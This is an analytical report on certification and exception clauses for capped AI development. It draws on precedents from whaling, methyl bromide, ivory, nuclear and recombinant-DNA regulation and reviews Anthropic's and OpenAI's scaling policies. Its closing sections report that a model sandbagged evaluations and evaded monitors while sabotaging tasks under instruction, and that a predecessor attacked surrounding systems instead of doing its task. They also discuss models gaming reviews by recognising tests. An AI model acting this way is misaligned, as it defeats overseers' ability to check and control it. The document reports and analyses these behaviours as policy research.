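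Fees would discourage companies from submitting systems they know are dangerous. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that 5% of ineffective drugs pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and does. If there were 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, and 80% of the effective ones passed, 56% of approved drugs would not work. If only 0.5% of ineffective drugs passed, applying with one would be unprofitable again.

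A certificate could be worth much more than a drug, and large rewards could increase the share of candidates that are dangerous. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, about 4.3% of the systems that passed on their first attempt would be dangerous, almost the same as if the share stayed at 10% and each candidate had five attempts. To discourage applicants who know their system is dangerous, the fee must be at least the value of the certificate times the chance that a dangerous system passes. If the certificate is worth an assumed $50 billion and that chance is 10%, the minimum fee is $5 billion per attempt.

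*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to an applicant that keeps collecting evidence and stops when the results look good. The evidence goes into a running score that starts at 1. The reviewers design it so that an unsafe system's average score never exceeds 1, no matter when the applicant stops. An unsafe system therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100. If a certificate required a score of 100, a single fee of $500 million would be enough in the same example. Attempts would no longer need a limit, because every bad result would stay in the score.

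Fees don't deter a company that sincerely believes its dangerous system is safe. They also favour rich companies, and a government could reimburse its own companies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), which studies how a regulator should set its approval threshold when companies choose whether to apply, assumes that the regulator knows their revenue and costs, but nobody knows what the first certificate for a very powerful system would be worth. Neither calculation works if a model can recognise the test, because a dangerous system could then build up a good score.

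Certificates could expire unless the holder passed a new review, and reviewers could revoke them when new evidence appeared, though revocation does little once a developer has published a model's weights. If each renewal independently caught 90% of dangerous systems, only one in ten of those that had slipped through would survive the first renewal. But if each renewal also wrongly rejected 5% of safe systems, about 23% of them would lose their certificates over five renewals, so companies would hesitate to build a business on a certificate.

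Reviewers could publish their refusals, so a company rejected in one country could not quietly apply in another. Outsiders could also check whether standards had slipped. But a detailed refusal might reveal trade secrets or expose a system's weaknesses to attackers, and outsiders would learn little from a brief one. Companies might also delay applying until they had practised in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators examine training runs as well as models in use, which would let them see some of the attempts a company never submits.

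A cap on the number of certificates would limit the total risk even if the review were worse than anyone thought. With five attempts allowed, the chance that at least one certified system is dangerous is about 12% for three certificates and 36% for ten. But a cap takes no account of evidence, so a safer system could lose its place to a more dangerous one that applied earlier. It would also encourage companies to hurry and governments to fight over the places.

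### When nothing passes

Reviewers can prevent all these kinds of erosion by refusing every application, and they may end up doing so without intending to. If they approve a dangerous system, they will be blamed for any disaster it causes, but few people will notice if they refuse a safe one. Each state may also add its own tests. If safe systems have an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 requirements, only about 36% will pass them all.

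Borderline systems are especially hard to certify. In Zhang and colleagues' method, halving the margin by which a system meets the standard roughly quadruples the test data needed to prove that it does. In their experiments on a public dataset of digits, the procedure rejected every update to a model, including one that improved average accuracy, because there was too little data to certify any of them. After a refusal, the company in their scheme keeps its existing model and loses only the improvement. A treaty could likewise let states keep using the systems they already have.

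A state can also block certificates for reasons unrelated to safety. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could each veto carveouts, and whichever was behind would have a reason to do so. Requiring a state to give reasons for its veto would help only if some other body could overrule poorly justified vetoes.

Rosendorff and Milner's model suggests that a government under enough pressure would leave an agreement whose exception nobody can use, because such an exception is equivalent to one with an infinite cost. In their model, the cost of using the exception, K, also falls when governments care less about future cooperation. A government that expected superintelligence soon might see little value in cooperation afterwards, so it would tolerate only an exception with a low K, just when the systems under review were most dangerous.

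The states might not agree on whether the review was too strict. Suppose reviewers with the assumed error rates refuse ten systems in a row. A government that thinks 90% of candidates are safe will conclude that the review is broken, because it puts the chance of ten refusals from a working review at about two in a billion. A government that thinks 90% are dangerous puts the chance at about 13% and will find nothing strange. The first government may leave the treaty because of the refusals, while the second sees them as proof that the treaty works.

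The states could measure the review's errors directly by submitting some models with planted dangers and others too weak to do serious harm, without telling the reviewers which were which. They could then count how often the reviewers approved a dangerous model or refused a weak one. But no one can yet supply a very capable model that is known to be safe, so this test could not measure wrongful refusals at the top tier, where the states would be most likely to disagree.

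## What happened to other international caps that had a way out?

This kind of design has been tried only in other fields. Governments have limited whaling, the ivory trade, nuclear explosions and a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and in each case they left some lawful way to exceed the limit. The United States loosened the safety tiers in its genetic engineering rules as scientists learned more, though those rules are national.

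### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which states created under a 1946 convention to regulate hunting, voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season and required the commission to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990. The clause therefore worked like a ceiling of zero that better science could raise.

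The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling could be lifted or avoided in three ways. The commission could adopt new catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A member could also remain exempt by lodging an objection within a fixed period, and the notes to the *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* record that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did this. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States had threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Article VIII of the 1946 convention also lets each government give its own nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government chooses how many whales can be killed, and the commission's scientists can comment on a permit but cannot stop it.

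The scientists did what the 1982 clause asked, but they finished late. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) explains that the pause was introduced partly because existing methods could not produce safe catch limits. The scientists spent eight years developing a formula that calculates a limit from estimates of current whale numbers and past catches. The less certain the estimates, the lower the limit, and a stock that appears to be below 54% of its original size gets a limit of zero. The scientists tested the formula on thousands of simulated whale populations before recommending it.

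The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (July 1992) reported that the commission might lift the ban the following April. The commission kept the ban, and Philip Hammond resigned as chair of its scientific committee in protest at its refusal to adopt the formula. The commission adopted the formula in 1994, but in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members also agreed not to use it until they had settled a complete management scheme, with inspectors and observers on whaling ships. They had good reason to want this, because Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them. But the condition was new, and the members never met it.

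The International Whaling Commission also refused small requests. In 1994 Japan asked for 50 minke whales for four coastal communities, and the commission's records show 9 votes in favour, 14 against and 7 abstentions. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2000* (2000), members were still exchanging comments that year on an inspection scheme that Japan had drafted. A group of governments tried again in 2010 but could not reach full consensus, so the chair and vice-chair wrote the compromise text in the commission's *Proposed Consensus Decision* (2010), which the members did not adopt. In 2018 the members rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and a majority declared that the commission's purpose was now to conserve whales.

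Meanwhile, Japan expanded its whaling under scientific permits. It started a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, the year it began to withdraw its objections, and planned to kill about 300 minke whales a year, later raised to 400. Under a second programme, which started in 2005, it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that the second programme's permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. The judges noted that Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under that programme and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The next year Japan began a new programme, with a planned catch of 333 minke whales a year.

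Japan left the International Whaling Commission in mid-2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its limit for the rest of that year was 227 whales, compared with about 640 a year under its last research programmes. Norway never withdrew its objection to the commission's moratorium. Both countries set their limits with versions of a formula that the commission requested but does not use itself.

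An AI treaty could run into the same problem if its members stopped agreeing on the purpose of the ceiling. The formula calculated how many whales people could safely kill, but by the 1990s many members of the whaling commission thought that people should not kill whales at all. A safety review would likewise not address the objections of a government that opposed superintelligence because of unemployment or the concentration of power. Mistakes might also be harder to correct under an AI treaty. If the commission had set a catch limit too high, surveys would have shown the stock shrinking over several years, and it could have cut the limit. The members of an AI treaty might have less time to respond after certifying a dangerous system.

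### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pumped into soil before planting to kill pests and weeds. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, unless the members agreed that a particular use was critical.

A use counts as critical only if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and there is no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment, according to the test quoted in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The applicant must also show that existing stocks cannot meet the need. Governments have to apply by 24 January, according to the Montreal Protocol's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. An exemption covers only the amount and the year that the members approve.

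A committee of specialists examines each request. In 2024 it had eighteen members from fifteen countries, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024), the yearly report of the protocol's expert panel on technology. Members declare their interests and decide by consensus whether to recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or to ask the government for more information. The member states then make the final decision together.

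At first, the exemption seemed likely to defeat the phase-out. The American campaign group Pesticide Action Network reported that US use of methyl bromide had already fallen to 30% of its 1991 level by 2003. For 2005, the first year of the supposed phase-out, the members approved US exemptions equal to 37% of the 1991 level. In *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), the group complained that American consumption would rise in the year it was meant to end.

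Governments had limited the damage with a compromise that year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that they set separate caps on how much a country could use and how much it could produce, so growers had to draw on stocks for the difference. In 2005 American growers used 7,170 tonnes under the exemption, about 28% of the 1991 level. American companies' stocks also fell by about 3,000 tonnes, some of which may have gone to the same growers, so the campaigners' prediction is hard to check.

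After that, developed countries' exemptions never rose, and by 2025 they had almost disappeared. Developing countries' exemptions rose in 2016 and 2023, both times because South Africa received an exemption after a year without one, but they had ended by 2025. The table shows the tonnes the members approved, using figures TEAP collected.

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
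|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Phase-out not yet in force |
| 2007 | 9,161 | Phase-out not yet in force |
| 2009 | 5,255 | Phase-out not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Phase-out not yet in force |
| 2013 | 611 | Phase-out not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

Governments filed more than 140 requests for critical uses of methyl bromide for 2005 and one for 2025. Requests fell mainly because growers found other methods, such as steam, grafting, growing plants without soil, and different chemicals. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* includes ginger, golf courses, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios among the American uses that stopped being critical. The procedure also reduced requests. The committee started from the last amount approved, so a government had to justify every tonne again each year.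 It also had to submit a plan for ending the use.

The last request came from Canada, for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government accepts no other soil fumigant because of groundwater concerns. Canada's total stayed at 5.26 tonnes from 2015 to 2020. In *Decision XXXVI/8*, the Montreal Protocol's members allowed it 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and noted its commitment not to apply for 2026. None of the four volumes listed in TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) evaluates critical uses.

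These figures cover only approved amounts. The committee thinks that countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks, so some growers may still be using the gas without applying. A separate exemption has also survived for methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods. The limits never counted this use, as the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* confirm for developing countries. It needs no yearly request, and it stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year through the 2010s. Importing countries often require the treatment, so the lack of a yearly review is probably not the only reason this use lasted.

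Applying the same procedure to AI would raise two problems. First, the harm from methyl bromide is proportional to the amount, and the protocol counts a tonne as 0.6 tonnes of the standard CFC, so members who wrongly approved ten tonnes did a small and calculable amount of damage. One wrongly certified AI system might do all the damage at once. Second, the critical-use test is based on whether the applicant could manage without the gas, not whether the gas is safe. Farmers wanted clean soil and did not care how they got it, but an AI company may want the most capable system for its own sake.

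An AI treaty could still borrow this test by requiring applicants to show that no system below the ceiling could do the job. That would rule out many requests before reviewers had to judge alignment.

### Ivory

In 1989 the members of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, banned all international trade in ivory. Poaching slowed and many elephant populations recovered. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe then argued that their herds were healthy and that income from ivory would pay for conservation. *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants* recounts that in 1997 the members agreed to move those countries' elephants to a less strict category. They did the same for South Africa's elephants in 2000.

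The way out was a one-off sale of government ivory stockpiles, mostly tusks from elephants that had died naturally. The members decided which countries could sell, and a committee of members approved the buyers. Japan bought about 50 tonnes in 1999. Nobody could tell what effect the sale had, because there was no regular count of poached elephants, so CITES set up a monitoring programme before it allowed another sale. In 2007 the members agreed by consensus to a second sale and a nine-year moratorium on new proposals from the four countries. In late 2008 China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45.

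Supporters expected legal ivory to lower the price and make poaching less profitable. In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, a working paper without peer review, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) explain why the opposite might happen. When legal ivory is on sale, smugglers can pass off illegal ivory as legal, which lowers their costs. Buyers who had avoided ivory because it was banned may also decide it is acceptable. To illustrate the first effect, Hsiang and Sekar quote a report that Chinese dealers sold legal carvings but kept their photo identity cards, then used the cards for carvings from smuggled tusks.

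They measured the effect using the share of elephants found dead at each monitoring site that had been killed by poachers, with data from 77 sites in 38 countries from 2003 to 2013. They removed the permanent differences between sites and looked for a jump in 2008. They found that illegal ivory production rose abruptly by about 66% and smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%.

CITES's own technical advisers rejected this in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They said poaching had been rising since 2006 and, apart from a dip in 2009, climbed steadily to a peak in 2011, with no jump in 2008. They also listed other possible causes, including the financial crisis and a fall in shipping costs.

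Much of the dispute is about how to average the sites. Suppose one site finds 2 elephant carcasses a year and another finds 200. In the first year, poachers killed none of the 2 and 100 of the 200. In the second, they killed one of the 2 and 100 of the 200. The average share killed by poachers rises from 25% to 50% if each site counts equally, but only from 49.5% to 50% if each carcass does. Hsiang and Sekar counted sites equally, and the CITES advisers think they should have given more weight to sites with more carcasses.

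The economists Do, Levchenko and Ma reran the analysis in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* and found the jump only at small sites. Seven of the 77 sites accounted for more than half of the poached elephants in the data. They also calculated that the jump would no longer be statistically significant if rangers had wrongly classified seven of nearly 1,000 carcasses as poached in 2008. Ivory prices in Africa and China showed no marked change that year either, but poaching could have increased without changing the price, because Hsiang and Sekar had already shown that easier smuggling pushes the price down while new demand pushes it up.

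Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016) that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and that the moratorium dated from 2007. None of the sixteen other variables they examined had jumped in 2008. They wrote that weighting the sites correctly gave almost the same result. The World Bank's *Weekly links September 30* also quotes them as saying that Do and colleagues had made coding and statistical errors, and that the jump appeared at large sites once these were corrected.

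Researchers have not settled the question. The *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* says that the role of CITES in protecting elephants is still disputed, and notes that rhinoceros poaching surged from 2007 under a complete ban. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption* finds that poaching also varies with the price of ivory. But neither side found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters of the sale had predicted. Whatever the cause, *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa* reports that the savannah elephant population fell by 30% between 2007 and 2015. CITES members have approved no further sale.

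Certified AI systems could affect illegal ones in similar ways. If companies routinely sold systems above the ceiling, an unlicensed one would attract less attention, and rivals who saw what a certified system could do would want one too. Inspectors could identify a certified model by the fingerprint of its weights, an advantage over customs officers, who can't tell a legal tusk from a poached one by looking. The CITES monitoring programme is also worth copying, but even with the measurement planned years in advance, experts using the same data disagreed about the result.

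### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids members without nuclear weapons to build nuclear explosives of any kind, but Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions, on the understanding that the nuclear powers would supply and control the devices.

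India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India broke no treaty it had joined, but few other governments believed the description, because an explosive powerful enough to dig a harbour could also destroy a city. India tested weapons openly in 1998.

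In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful, so their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions applied the same limit to any single civil explosion. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could measure each one separately. If the total was above 150 kilotons, observers from the other side had to be present. The treaty took effect in December 1990, after both countries had stopped carrying out such explosions.

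The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. China had wanted to keep civil ones legal, and the negotiators agreed to a clause that would be very hard to use. Under Article VIII, a conference ten years after the treaty takes effect may consider allowing peaceful explosions if a member asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus and then draft an amendment that ruled out any military benefit, and a single vote against the amendment would defeat it. The clause has never been used because the treaty has still not taken effect. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

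The exception for peaceful nuclear explosions is a warning about exceptions that depend on purpose, such as the research permits and carveouts in some AI proposals. Inspectors cannot tell from a nuclear explosive what its owner intends to do with it, and a general-purpose model that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons. Keeping the nuclear exception closed did little economic harm, because engineers could dig canals with ordinary explosives and no large industry was waiting for permission. An AI treaty whose exception stayed closed would hold back some of the world's richest companies, giving their governments much more reason to challenge it or leave.

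### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that matched the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned those precautions into guidelines.

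The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as copying the genes for the most potent toxins. For the others they set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory using good working practices, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks. They also set levels of biological containment, based on how poorly the host bacterium survived outside the laboratory. The second level allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive. A researcher who wanted to put random pieces of monkey DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* needed either a P4 laboratory and bacteria of this second level, or a P3 laboratory and even weaker bacteria.

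The NIH director decided when to change the levels, on the advice of an expert committee and after publishing the proposals for comment. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding. The rules did not bind private companies, but most companies followed them voluntarily.

Evidence soon suggested that the biologists had overestimated the danger. At a workshop in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would seldom make working animal proteins by chance. To test the feared case directly, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Mice that received bacteria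 with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected, although the virus itself infects mice easily.

The NIH loosened the rules in steps. It lowered many of the containment levels from January 1979, and a year later it let researchers do most work with the laboratory strain at P1. The monkey DNA experiment went from P4 to P1 in under four years. By the early 1980s the agency had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review. Scientists have since done enormous numbers of such experiments, and none is known to have caused an epidemic.

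Critics objected at the time that the NIH funded the research it regulated, and that most of the evidence came from scientists who wanted to do the work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel allowed the work with some extra precautions. The later safety record suggests that the NIH was right, but it does not show that the agency would have noticed in time if it had been wrong.

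AI reviewers would have a harder task than the NIH. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed the same, so evidence about it remained valid, while each new generation of AI models may have abilities that the last one lacked. The mice experiment could also be done on a small scale in a sealed room, with bacteria that could not recognise a test. OpenAI's attempt to train a dangerous version of gpt-oss-120B before its release resembles that experiment, but the equivalent for a superintelligence would mean building the system that reviewers fear. The NIH also answered to only one government, so no rival had a reason to block its decisions.

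### Which exceptions grew and which shrank

Two of the treaties had more than one exception, and these did not develop in the same way, so the table lists them separately.

| Exception | What happened to it | Substitutes for applicants | Who set the amount | Independent experts | Cost of one wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling: new catch limits | Stayed shut | Other food | Three-quarters of members | Yes, but members set their advice aside | Moderate, and visible in surveys |
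| Whaling: scientific permits | Grew until a court intervened | Research that does not kill whales, in many cases | The government issuing the permit | Could only comment | Moderate |
| Methyl bromide: critical uses | Shrank almost to nothing | Yes, and they improved | All members, every year | Yes, and members relied heavily on them | Small |
| Methyl bromide: traded goods | Stayed about level | For some goods | The user country, with no limit | No yearly review | Small |
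| Ivory sales | Two sales, then shut | Other luxury materials | All members | Measured the effect but did not approve sales | Possibly many elephants |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Shut | Ordinary explosives | Consensus of members | None | A new nuclear power |
| Recombinant DNA | Loosened as intended | Few | One agency | Yes, as advisers | Feared to be high, but proved low |

Exceptions shrank or closed most easily when applicants had another way to get what they wanted. This fits methyl bromide and nuclear explosions but not scientific whaling, which expanded even though researchers can learn a great deal about whales without killing them. Japan was probably defending its whaling industry as well as doing research, and no substitute for killing whales would have helped the industry.

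Publishing the amounts seems to help only if someone other than the user has to approve them. Japan announced how many whales it planned to kill, and that number still rose for almost two decades. By contrast, methyl bromide users faced a vote on their tonnage every year.

Independent experts influenced decisions when the people in charge agreed on the goal. The whaling commission had some of the best scientific advice of any of these bodies but did not act on it, because its members disagreed about the goal. The NIH director and his advisers wanted the research to continue if it was safe, so evidence about safety was enough to change the rules. American and Chinese leaders might agree that they want powerful AI once it is safe, but the voting members of an AI treaty could include many states that do not want it even then.

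AI differs most from the cases where exceptions worked well in how much harm an error could do. Members could be wrong about a few tonnes of methyl bromide without serious harm, and the NIH found an inexpensive way to test its worst fear. When governments thought a single mistake might create a new nuclear power, they required consensus for an exception, and nobody has been able to use it.

Five chosen cases cannot show which of these features matters. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in sixteen ways, and seven exceptions can cover fewer than half of them. Recombinant DNA is on the list because its tiers loosened, so it cannot show how often tiers do. A list that began with failed safety rules might suggest the opposite. The labels are also open to dispute, since a government that opposes whaling would say that the commission's exception worked perfectly. A random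 sample of treaties, like the one Koremenos used to study time limits, would be a better test, although few of those treaties would have exceptions that depend on scientific evidence.

We also can't tell what would have happened without the way out. The 1982 whaling vote needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32, and got 25. A permanent ban, without the clause promising a reassessment, would have failed if two of those 25 governments had voted no.

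## What happened when AI companies made their own scaling conditional on safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each used a similar design internally. In 2023 both published policies that defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. By the end of 2026 both had delayed work in order to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

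A company policy is much weaker than a treaty because the company judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy at any time, and because the policy binds no other developer. If one company stops alone, its rivals may overtake it, whereas a treaty would require them to stop too, provided inspectors could check. A treaty might therefore have avoided the problem where a company loosened its policy because of competition, but it would have the same problem where a company judged its own evidence generously, unless the reviewers were independent.

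### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to test for the next level whenever the effective compute of its models grew fourfold, including during training. It also promised that if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were adequate.

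The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrow emergency exception. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the rules if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

Hubinger's view that such a policy was a pause with a written condition for ending it quickly drew objections. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit, objected that the policies set no acceptable level of risk and used vague thresholds. He wanted to call them voluntary safety commitments. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea, supported the policies but did not think they could replace regulation. He thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world could agree on one.

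Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not pause. Eight days earlier, it had changed its ASL-3 security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights from stealing them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the company had weakened the requirement just before it took effect.

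Anthropic had also widened the exception based on rivals' behavior. A version of its scaling policy published in October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

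Every developer could use the same argument. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if they drop their safeguards. When four have done so, the total risk is about 7.8%, and the fifth raises it to 9.6%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to the risk the other four create, even though the five together create all of it.

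Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause. The policy instead committed the company to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated the precautions Anthropic would take regardless of what other companies did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

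Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped. The company also thought that one company could not achieve some of the highest-level safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, without government help.

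Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months, and the company announced no pause in training under it. The critics were right that a company could remove the condition before it became burdensome. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals may still be correct, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets out how the company evaluates its most advanced models and which safeguards they need before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first version had four levels of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or below.

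OpenAI's April 2025 update kept two capability levels, High and Critical. High-level AI could make existing threats worse, and Critical-level AI could create entirely new ones, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters*. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards that level required.

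The update also said that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

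The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it still lets the least careful developer set a minimum that everyone else needs only to exceed. The public announcement is a useful check that a treaty could copy, but OpenAI's clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that the risk has changed.

### How GPT-6 Astra passed the Critical threshold

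In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to test the Critical level. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

- On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
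- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so was a significant number of Astra workloads.
- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September it named Astra Critical and judged that the safeguards were sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released Astra. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity features, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

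The evidence for the designation was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

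The new controls required substantial computing power and staff time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most urgent alerts, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a real breach.

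### A review that worked, or a ceiling that gave way

On the favourable reading, OpenAI did what it had said it would. It disclosed the result within a day, before it was certain, and accepted delays and costs while it strengthened its safeguards. It kept the most dangerous abilities from most users. The safeguards on the broadly available version were strict enough that they might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

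Some of the test results also support this reading. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding computers in 56% of cases instead of solving its task, while Astra never did.

On the unfavourable reading, OpenAI moved the ceiling as soon as a valuable model reached it. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it named Astra Critical. It also decided what the new safeguards had to be only after the model had reached the threshold. On 18 August the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements for its research, so some of them were unfinished eleven days after the warning. Some work on Astra continued throughout,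 although the 2025 text called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had specified enough of them for the work it allowed.

The favourable test results have limits too. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The attacker would still face other safeguards, including automated filters and account checks, but people at the same company both built and judged them.

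OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When told to, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and could sometimes evade monitors while sabotaging a task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that these results came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

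This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but monitors that read a model's reasoning will also flag it less often if it writes less about its bad intentions. The monitors also check actions, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI has since proposed monitorability as the test for passing a first shared threshold, and Astra was a step backwards on that measure.

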